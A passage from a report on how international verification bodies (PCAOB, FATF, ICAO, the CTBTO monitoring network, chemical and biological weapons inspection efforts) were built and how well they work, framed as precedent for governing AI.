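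This is good evidence that investors trusted accounts more under the new system. It does not show directly that the accounts became more accurate, or that the gain was worth the cost. It also cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of new penalties and standards. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had been an adviser to it, though the board did not fund the study.

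Foreign auditors provide another test, because some governments allowed PCAOB inspections and others refused them. Lamoreaux (2016) compared US-listed foreign companies whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors could not. Auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Shroff found that companies raised more outside money and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors outside the United States.

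Governments that refuse inspectors also differ in other ways from those that admit them, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. A study by Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), which Gipper and colleagues describe, avoids part of this problem by comparing clients of the same foreign audit firm. After a firm's first inspection, accounting figures became more closely related to share prices for clients whose audits were subject to inspection than for its other clients.

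The published reports seem to have been less useful. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 early PCAOB reports, 250 of which listed no weaknesses, and found that firms with worse reports did not go on to lose market share, even after allowing for the number of weaknesses expected given a firm's size and record. Peer review opinions had affected clients' choices. Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to the PCAOB not publishing an overall grade or the faults in quality control, both of which peer reviewers had published. They conclude that outsiders knew less about audit firms than they had under peer review.

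*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* reports nearly the opposite result. PCAOB reports could distinguish good auditors from bad ones, judged by restatements and other signs in clients' accounts, while peer review opinions could not. Both findings may be right, because a report can identify a weak auditor without any client acting on it. The managers who help choose an auditor do not always want a strict one. Investors could also gain confidence from knowing that somebody inspects auditors, even without reading the reports.

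### China and the threat of delisting

Many foreign companies that sell shares in New York use auditors in their home countries, where American inspectors have no right of entry. After 2002 most governments reached agreements with the United States about access. China remained the exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), and in 2009 its securities regulator issued rules that limited what American regulators could see. Chinese officials treated audit papers as a matter of sovereignty and said the papers might contain state secrets. The same conflict between transparency and security blocks arms agreements.

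For years investors could buy shares in Chinese companies whose auditors the PCAOB had not inspected. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the PCAOB to decide each year whether a foreign government was preventing complete inspections. If so, companies that used the affected auditors would have to disclose it, and after three consecutive years the SEC would ban trading in their shares. The PCAOB had no power over the Chinese government, so the Act instead threatened the companies' access to US stock exchanges.

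In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were blocking its inspections and investigations. About 200 companies, worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, faced a ban, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the protocol, the PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete working papers, keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits.

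The board tested the agreement before accepting that it had access. The PCAOB (2022) sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. They chose the kinds of audit that China had refused to show them, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits, added one more at each firm as they learned about its other work, and picked an eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. Chinese officials handed over every document and produced every witness. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding against China, and the countdown to a ban ended.

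In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. It said high deficiency rates were normal in places it inspected for the first time. The inspections found faults that inspectors had been missing, but the sample was too small and too weighted toward difficult cases to show how common such faults were in China. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million.

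The threat of delisting very probably led China to grant access. China had refused for well over a decade and gave way 20 months after the law passed, before any ban could take effect. The Chinese government could also protect its secrets by having companies leave American exchanges. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A company that leaves is eventually free of American inspectors, and American investors can no longer trade its shares there.

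The PCAOB must reconsider its position at least once a year and can make a new finding at any time. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. No finding was in effect in late 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Inspections now take place in mainland China as well as Hong Kong. In October 2026 Logothetis watched one in Shanghai, on the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB head since the agreement, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) noted that Washington was by then examining the agreement more closely.

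### The forum of national regulators

Few other audit regulators could threaten foreign companies with the loss of a market as large as the American one. The biggest audit networks operate almost everywhere, but each consists of legally separate national firms, and each country's regulator normally inspects only the firms that audit companies listed on its own markets. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but it inspects only audits connected with American listings.

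In 2006 regulators from 18 jurisdictions founded the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) to compare their findings. Its members inspect audit firms under their own laws, while the forum collects their results, helps them exchange methods and information, and meets the leaders of the global audit firm networks. The forum has no inspectors, cannot fine anyone and, unlike the Financial Action Task Force, does not grade its members.

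Regulators from 52 jurisdictions contributed to the forum's 2025 survey. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits of listed companies with at least one finding had increased since 2022, although findings had generally declined since the surveys began in 2014. The forum urged the networks to identify the causes and correct them. National regulators select audits and define findings differently, so the survey is more useful for identifying problems shared by a network's member firms than for comparing the quality of auditors across countries.

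## Rating governments instead of inspecting companies

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grade governments on how well they supervise their own banks and airlines, which the forum of audit regulators does not do. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, as has Wagman (2026) in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*.

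### A task force without a treaty

G7 leaders, worried about drug money passing through banks, set up FATF in the economic declaration of their 1989 Paris summit. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), they wanted it to study laundering techniques, what governments had already done, and what was still missing. The task force brought together the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states. It had no treaty to negotiate or ratify, and published forty recommendations in April 1990. The recommendations were broadly that countries should make laundering a crime and that their banks should identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments.

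These recommendations are not binding until a government writes them into its own law. FATF's members at first relied on reviewing one another and rejected a blacklist. They began naming countries only in 2000, and the present system of lists dates from about 2010. Most countries outside FATF belong to one of nine regional bodies that use the same standards.

FATF had no treaty to amend, so it could take on new tasks quickly. It moved from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crime in 1996, according to CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit. It added terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FinCEN's *FATF Publications*, a US government list, dates FATF's special recommendations on the subject to October 2001. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, took about six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to approve the Additional Protocol.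 But FATF had an easier job, because its members could reuse rules that already made banks identify customers and report suspicious payments, and few governments would have wanted to object so soon after the attacks. Each country still had to change its own laws.

### From evaluation to listing

FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations because experts from some countries assess another. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the steps. At least six months before the visit, FATF's secretariat sets a timetable, and the country starts supplying laws, data and other evidence. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, then spends roughly ten working days in the country. The team assesses whether the country's laws match the standards (technical compliance) and whether they work in practice (effectiveness). It then discusses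 drafts with the government for at least 27 weeks. Finally, the plenary, the meeting of all FATF's members, debates the report and decides the final text.

The plenary also updates the lists three times a year. A country with serious gaps goes on the grey list if it commits to a plan for closing them. Iraq's evaluation, for example, dates from November 2024. FATF grey-listed the country in June 2026, eight years after last removing it from monitoring, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. Iraq's plan calls for better detection of informal money transfer services, more reports of suspicious transactions and more prosecutions.

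To leave the list, a country must complete its plan and satisfy assessors on another visit. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco did so in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) listed 22 grey-listed countries and territories in February, and later changes reduced the number to 18.

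| List | Who was on it after October 2026 | What FATF asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | 18 countries and territories, including Iraq, Kuwait and Vietnam | Banks should consider the listing when they judge risk |
| Black list, lower level | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Black list, higher level | Iran and North Korea | Countermeasures, such as restricting or ending transactions |

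### How banks turn a listing into a cost

Grey-listing does not forbid payments, and in the United States it does not by itself require banks to run extra checks on every customer connected with the listed country (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). But American banks must consider how well a foreign bank's home country controls money laundering before handling payments for that bank. A compliance officer who ignores a listing may have to explain that decision to a regulator later, and gains little if nothing goes wrong.

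Most countries are vulnerable to a FATF listing through correspondent banking, in which a large bank in a centre such as New York holds accounts for foreign banks so that they can make and receive payments in dollars. Many large banks sort countries by risk in automated systems, which they typically update when FATF publishes its lists. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, a bank can then monitor its correspondents in a listed country more closely, lower its limits on dealings with them, or suspend the relationship. An honest importer there may wait longer for a payment or pay more for credit.

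Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this mechanism market enforcement. It should work when banks trust the assessor's judgement and when the listed country has to compete for foreign capital.

### Does listing change laws and capital flows?

Morse found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF's standards require. Interviews also suggest that officials and industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the lists. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting was like "a gun to the head".

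Economists disagree about how much a listing reduces financial flows into a country. For 2010 to 2015, Morse estimated that a listing reduced banking inflows by about 15 per cent. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, looked at all capital inflows into 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had listed. The difficulty is that a country with weak institutions may lose investment whether or not FATF lists it. Researchers therefore have to control for other causes, but they had 2,842 candidate variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. Kida and Paetzold used a technique called lasso, which chooses the weights β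 to minimise

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|.

Here y is the capital inflow, x the set of candidate variables, and n the number of observations. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalizes every nonzero weight, so variables that explain little drop out. A larger λ removes more of them. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso twice, first to find the variables that predict inflows and then to find those that predict listing. They then estimated the effect of listing in an ordinary regression that included both sets.

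On average, inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that would be $760 million less per quarter. The estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, so other troubles in that period may have contributed. With one quarter on either side, the estimate falls to 4.8 per cent. Listings also made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations.

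Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Slow economic decline would not normally produce such a break, so this is better evidence that the listing itself does some damage. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list.

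Other researchers have found no reliable effect. Morse's regression included only ten listed countries because data on the others were missing. When these researchers reran a simpler version with 47, the fall in banking flows shrank to less than 3 per cent, which could easily be chance. They also found no consistent effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid. One reason, their interviews with compliance specialists suggest, is that banks screen customers against dozens of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so one more warning about a whole country may add little. But their main estimate for banking flows is so imprecise that it is compatible with a fall of about a third and does not rule out Morse's figure.

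The real cost is probably closer to Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate than to Kida and Paetzold's, and it varies a lot between countries. A government acts on the loss it expects, so the threat of listing can lead it to change its laws even if the average loss is small. The threat may work less well once officials have seen many countries listed without much harm.

### Paper laws, poor countries and powerful ones

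Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received low effectiveness ratings, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. There is evidence of the same problem among firms. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers whose requests should have aroused suspicion, naming FATF made no significant difference to how the firms responded.

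FATF has responded by giving more weight to effectiveness in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. This should make it harder for governments to pass with good laws alone. But assessors can count prosecutions and suspicious transaction reports much more easily than they can measure undetected laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern money flows and don't show that listing reduces crime.

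The costs also fall unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and De Koker and colleagues (2023) linked listing to cuts in development aid. These countries often have the fewest trained investigators and regulators. In October 2026 FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for them, so that they can start with the reforms that matter most. FATF also asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. Banks might ignore that request, because they carry the legal risk of keeping a doubtful client and most of the harm from closing an account falls on migrants and small firms.

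Powerful countries face less pressure. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are on the grey list, but no G7 country is, although Findley and colleagues found banks in the main financial centres among the worst offenders. Large countries do go through the same evaluations. The plenary adopted a report on the United States in October 2026, for publication in December, and FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey. But the penalty affects powerful countries less. A listing hurts because banks in places like New York become cautious about the listed country, and they cannot cut the United States off from its own currency.

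### Aviation safety audits

The United States began rating foreign aviation regulators before ICAO did. After a Colombian airliner crashed on Long Island in 1990, journalists questioned how well the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised foreign airlines. The FAA sent teams to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, and made the programme permanent in August 1992, according to an FAA order. It began publishing its ratings in 1994, as the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) records.

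The FAA rates each country's aviation regulator rather than individual airlines, and now uses two categories. When it moved Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Poor government supervision therefore hurts even careful airlines, which gives them a reason to lobby for better supervision.

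ICAO started with voluntary assessments in 1996. Its members then agreed to regular, mandatory audits, which began in January 1999, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The first audits covered crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, and the programme later expanded to air traffic services, airports and accident investigation. By the start of 2025, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states.

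Auditors work through a standard set of questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each one satisfactory or not. The country's score is

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country that satisfies the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. Each question counts equally, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safe operation.

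The questions fall under eight elements. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for 159 countries.

| Element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Government bodies and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
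| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores for the first five elements, which cover the laws and staff a government has put in place, rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years. Scores for the last three, which cover what the government does with them, rose by only 3.7. Aviation thus has a milder form of FATF's problem with laws that are passed but not put into practice.

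If a government lets an airline or airport operate below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a significant safety concern. It sends the technical details to every member state, and each state decides whether to restrict flights. ICAO explains that the declaration is about the government's supervision and does not necessarily mean that a particular aircraft or airport is unsafe.

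ICAO's members agreed in 2006 to publish audit results. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a country could at first post either a one-page chart or the full report, while officials in other countries could read a confidential full version. The public can now compare countries' scores on ICAO's website.

It is hard to tell how much the audits have improved safety. Since 1999, there have been far fewer fatal accidents than there would have been at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. ICAO gives its audits part of the credit, along with better technology and other safety measures, but its comparison cannot separate their effects. Repeat audits give more direct evidence about government supervision. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO considers earlier results when choosing whom to audit, so some of the improvement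 may be very low scores returning to normal.

### Where this design can work

Ratings change behaviour only if a bad rating threatens something a country values. Countries want access to dollar payments and American airports, much as China wanted its companies to keep their New York listings. Iran and North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, have much less to lose. In October 2026, after years of countermeasures, FATF was still calling on Iran to make terrorist financing a crime. Ratings also depend on the countries that control these markets being willing to restrict access, which gives a few rich countries great influence over a system that rates them too.

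Outsiders must also be able to see whether a government applies its rules. Assessors can read its laws, check inspectors' training and review the regulator's files. In aviation, crashes provide a further check, because fatal ones are hard to hide and repeated crashes in a country with high scores would cast doubt on the audit. Successful money laundering leaves no comparable public record, so FATF could wrongly rate a country's controls as effective for years without anyone noticing.

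## Building the checking methods before the treaty

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so other countries can record evidence of it themselves. Scientists spent almost four decades learning to distinguish this shaking from earthquakes before governments agreed in 1996 to ban all nuclear tests. They did much of this work when no such agreement was expected soon.

### From one buried bomb to Project Vela

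On 19 September 1957 the United States carried out the first nuclear test to keep all its radioactive products underground. The explosion was small, equal to 1.7 kilotons of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 400 kilometres away. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that scientists protested and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. The new figure was also doubtful, because it came from an Alaskan recording with many similar signals in the same 24 hours.

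Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how well monitoring could detect nuclear tests. They agreed that it could easily detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. A deeply buried test would produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Britain proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land, which would correctly identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the events it could not identify. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and American experts about 100, so they also disagreed about how often foreigners would enter Soviet territory. Nobody built the network, and the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

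Meanwhile the United States paid for better seismology. A panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner had called for more basic research, and the Defense Department started a programme, which became Project Vela, on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Its budget soon rose from $10 million to about $66 million a year. The department also paid for a worldwide network of seismographs, described in the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. The instruments were built and calibrated to one standard so that scientists could compare readings from different countries.

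In 1968 Norway agreed to host a large American-funded array, at a site well placed to record Soviet tests. It had 132 short-period sensors in 22 clusters over an area 110 kilometres across. A computer can shift and add the sensors' recordings so that a passing wave lines up while random noise partly cancels. If the noise is unrelated from one sensor to the next, combining n sensors improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, or about 11 for 132 sensors. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers compared the array's records with the American and Soviet lists of tests after the Cold War and found that it had recorded them all.

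By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but negotiators did not agree on a full ban for another quarter of a century.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded in 1973 that occasional expert meetings would not produce results. Several governments backed their idea of a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both Cold War alliances and from countries outside them, such as Sweden and India. They had to specify a network of stations, a way of sending the data and centres to process it, but they did not have to agree on whether to ban nuclear tests.

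The group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. In the 1970s the short reports went by telex over the weather services' network.

The first worldwide test, in 1984, used mainly these short reports. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, 34 countries also exchanged full recordings in the second test, which ran for seven weeks in 1991. Four experimental centres, including one in Moscow, analysed the recordings. The third test began in January 1995 with 60 countries taking part and a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia. By February 2000 the centre's reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events. Most of the data came from earthquakes, so the scientists could practise every day without needing nuclear explosions.

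Governments had begun negotiating a complete ban in 1994, under a mandate that included taking the group's work into account (the text is reproduced by the Acronym Institute). The negotiators drew on that work heavily, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. All three worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs the array, and took part in the process, but later events support their account. The treaty's organisation in Vienna took over the prototype centre's software, and many of the group's members went to work on the new system.

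### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 neither had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to measure the size of an explosion. That year they compared their methods on real explosions. Each country's scientists brought equipment to the other's test site, first in Nevada on 17 August and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

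The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed it from the nearest end. They could work out how powerful the explosion was from how fast the cable shortened. A 1988 White House statement kept by the Reagan Library called the method effective and non-intrusive, which is what its sponsors had hoped to show. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* reports that the experiment led to an agreed verification protocol and that the treaty entered into force in 1990.

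Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to design the experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987. The experiment resolved a technical disagreement that both governments already wanted to settle. The same two explosions would probably have achieved little in 1980.

### How the network finds an explosion

An underground explosion sends out fast compression waves, called P waves. Slower shear waves, called S waves, follow them. Suppose the P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and the S waves at 4.5. A station d kilometres away then records a gap between them of

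d/4.5 − d/8 seconds,

so a gap of 97 seconds puts the source about 1,000 kilometres away. One station's reading gives a circle on the map, and circles from three stations meet near a single point.

Real wave speeds vary with depth and region, and many stations record only the P waves clearly. Analysts therefore use a computer to look for the place x, depth z and starting time t₀ that minimise

Σ (tᵢ − t₀ − Tᵢ(x, z))²,

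where tᵢ is the arrival time at station i and Tᵢ the predicted travel time from that place. The calculation works only if all the signals come from the same event, so sorting signals into events is a large part of the job.

Analysts then try to rule out an earthquake. Nobody can drill tens of kilometres down to plant a bomb, so deep events are natural. Earthquakes also tend to produce stronger surface waves than explosions with P waves of the same size. But analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one by its seismic waves. For that, they need to detect radioactive particles or gases such as xenon, which may take days to drift to a station and may never escape from a well-sealed test.

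The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of the network at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Waves through the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | The same, as a supplement to the primary stations |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low sound in the air |
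| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles, and gases at 40 of the sites |

The plan calls for 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories. The treaty's signatories receive the time, position, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours.

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. This is a good record for an unfinished network, but North Korea announced the tests and made little effort to hide them. A small, concealed explosion would be harder to detect. The designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and the network can now detect explosions of about 500 tonnes, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. A state could try to keep a test below that size, or muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

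In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. An American official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The CTBTO (2026) said its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that the data could not establish their cause. The treaty allows its members to ask a suspected country for an explanation and, if necessary, send inspectors, but only once it enters into force.

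### A network without a treaty in force

India blocked the finished Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026).

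The network can run before the treaty enters into force because the treaty requires it to be ready on that day. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, commonly called the CTBTO, to build the network, and its preparations continue. The commission receives about $130 million a year from signatories and employs nearly 300 people. By the end of 2025, 42 of the 89 host countries had agreements in force that regulate its work there and exempt it from tax and customs duties. The stations also help to warn of tsunamis, which gives governments with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to keep paying.

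Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, but still operates all 32 facilities on its territory. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia continues to send their data to Vienna. He spoke during an exercise in Namibia where about 250 experts rehearsed inspecting a pretend test site. It was the third such exercise in 30 years, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Much of the CTBTO's equipment is ageing, and its members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027.

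### Trial inspections at chemical plants

The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had to arrange inspections of private factories with little idea of what these would involve. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found that nobody could estimate the staff and equipment needed without trying some inspections first.

Governments began to try the checking methods at home. The United States inspected a private chemical plant from 21 to 23 February 1989, and the Soviet Union and others then did the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists. France, Egypt and New Zealand were among those that reported their results to the negotiators. By 1988, Finland had published 13 reports on how to take and analyse samples.

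Britain tested inspections in harder places, running four trials at military sites where inspectors saw a random selection of what was there. It concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes these trials and an East German scheme, also tested by the United States, in which inspectors asked for more access only if a less intrusive step left doubts. The final treaty's rules on managed access, including the random choice of buildings, closely follow the British approach.

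The chemical industry helped to write the rules. Its associations supported the treaty in principle, provided it protected trade secrets, and they met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. In June 1991 they submitted joint proposals on verification. They particularly liked the idea of negotiating an agreement for each plant that would fix in advance what inspectors could see. Sweden thought these agreements too expensive, but the treaty kept them for plants handling the more dangerous listed chemicals. The companies did not get everything they wanted. The European association asked for one proposed type of extra inspection to cover only the most dangerous chemicals, but most Western governments disagreed.

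The plants and bases in the trials had volunteered and had nothing to hide. The trials therefore showed that inspectors could work without stealing secrets or stopping production, but not that they would catch a determined cheat. They also could not settle whether a government would be allowed to refuse an inspection altogether. In late 1991, after several years of trials, Greco found American officials increasingly inclined to keep some right of refusal. Governments gave up that right in the final text, which opened for signature in January 1993.

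### Biological weapons: a protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors to look for the secret Soviet programme. In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was feasible. VEREX examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone, but that some could be useful in combination.

Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By 2001 a draft of about 200 pages provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, investigations of suspected violations and a new organisation to run them. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and company secrets.

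The technical objection was serious. A few cells can multiply into a dangerous quantity within days, so a count of stocks would mean little. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and some dangerous microbes occur in nature. VEREX had mostly compared methods on paper. A few governments ran practice visits, but nobody ran anything like the seismologists' worldwide tests.

The decisive obstacle in 2001 was political. One powerful government, the United States, judged the protocol's benefits too small to justify its drawbacks, and weak checking methods made that judgement much easier to defend. Commercial secrecy explains the failure less well. Chemical companies had also worried about secrecy, but trials and a share in drafting the chemical weapons treaty largely satisfied them. America's European allies also had drug industries to protect, yet they wanted to continue negotiating.

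Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group failed to agree on a report in December 2025. After its August 2026 session, 93.5 per cent of the draft text was agreed or close to it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Agreement on the draft would not create inspectors, because its text on verification deals with what further discussions should cover.

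### What preparation can change

Preparation made the nuclear test ban quicker to negotiate. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, formal talks began in 1994, and the treaty was ready in August 1996. By then the negotiators had a working prototype of the monitoring system to copy. Without it, they would probably have argued for much longer about what sensors could detect, as their predecessors had in 1958.

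Better sensors did not make governments want the treaty, though. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and verification was only part of the reason. Corden points out that senators also had to consider whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests. Research can even help a government delay a decision, because the government can always ask for a lower detection threshold. Floyd expects the network to become more sensitive but says it will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Somebody has to decide how much detection is enough, and that depends on both the instruments and what a state would gain from a tiny secret test.

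Others hope to repeat the seismologists' success. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar expert group on nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The hardware company Amodo (2026) cites Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for its research on AI verification. The Group of Scientific Experts had advantages that may be hard to reproduce. Governments gave it long mandates and let it choose its own leaders, and national institutes paid for most of the work. Biology would probably benefit from such a group more than most fields, because years of trial inspections might show whether inspectors can tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

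## When verification bodies were founded: before or after failure

The seismologists could spend decades preparing for a test ban partly because no single disaster forced governments to hurry. Chesterman (2026), however, argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House (2026) makes the milder claim that lasting international regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone.

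The table gives the dates for the six main bodies. For the IAEA, the OPCW and the PCAOB, "real powers" means a legal right of entry. For FATF it means public naming, and for ICAO it means audits that governments had to accept.

| Body | First serious proposal | Founding instrument | First checks with real powers | Event usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1945, three-nation declaration | Statute, 1956 | 1962 | Bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 |
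| OPCW | 1980, start of treaty talks | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 1997 | Iraq's chemical attacks, late 1980s |
| CTBTO | 1958, plan for a seismic network | Test-ban treaty, 1996 | None yet | No single event |
| PCAOB | 1978, bill in Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | 2003 | Enron, 2001, and WorldCom, 2002 |
| FATF | 1989, G7 summit | Summit declaration, 1989 | 2000 | No single event |
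| ICAO audits | 1996, voluntary assessments | Members' resolution, 1998 | 1999 | Long Island air crash, 1990 |

The same dates give these lags in years.

| Body | Event to founding | Proposal to founding | Founding to first real checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 11 | 11 | 6 |
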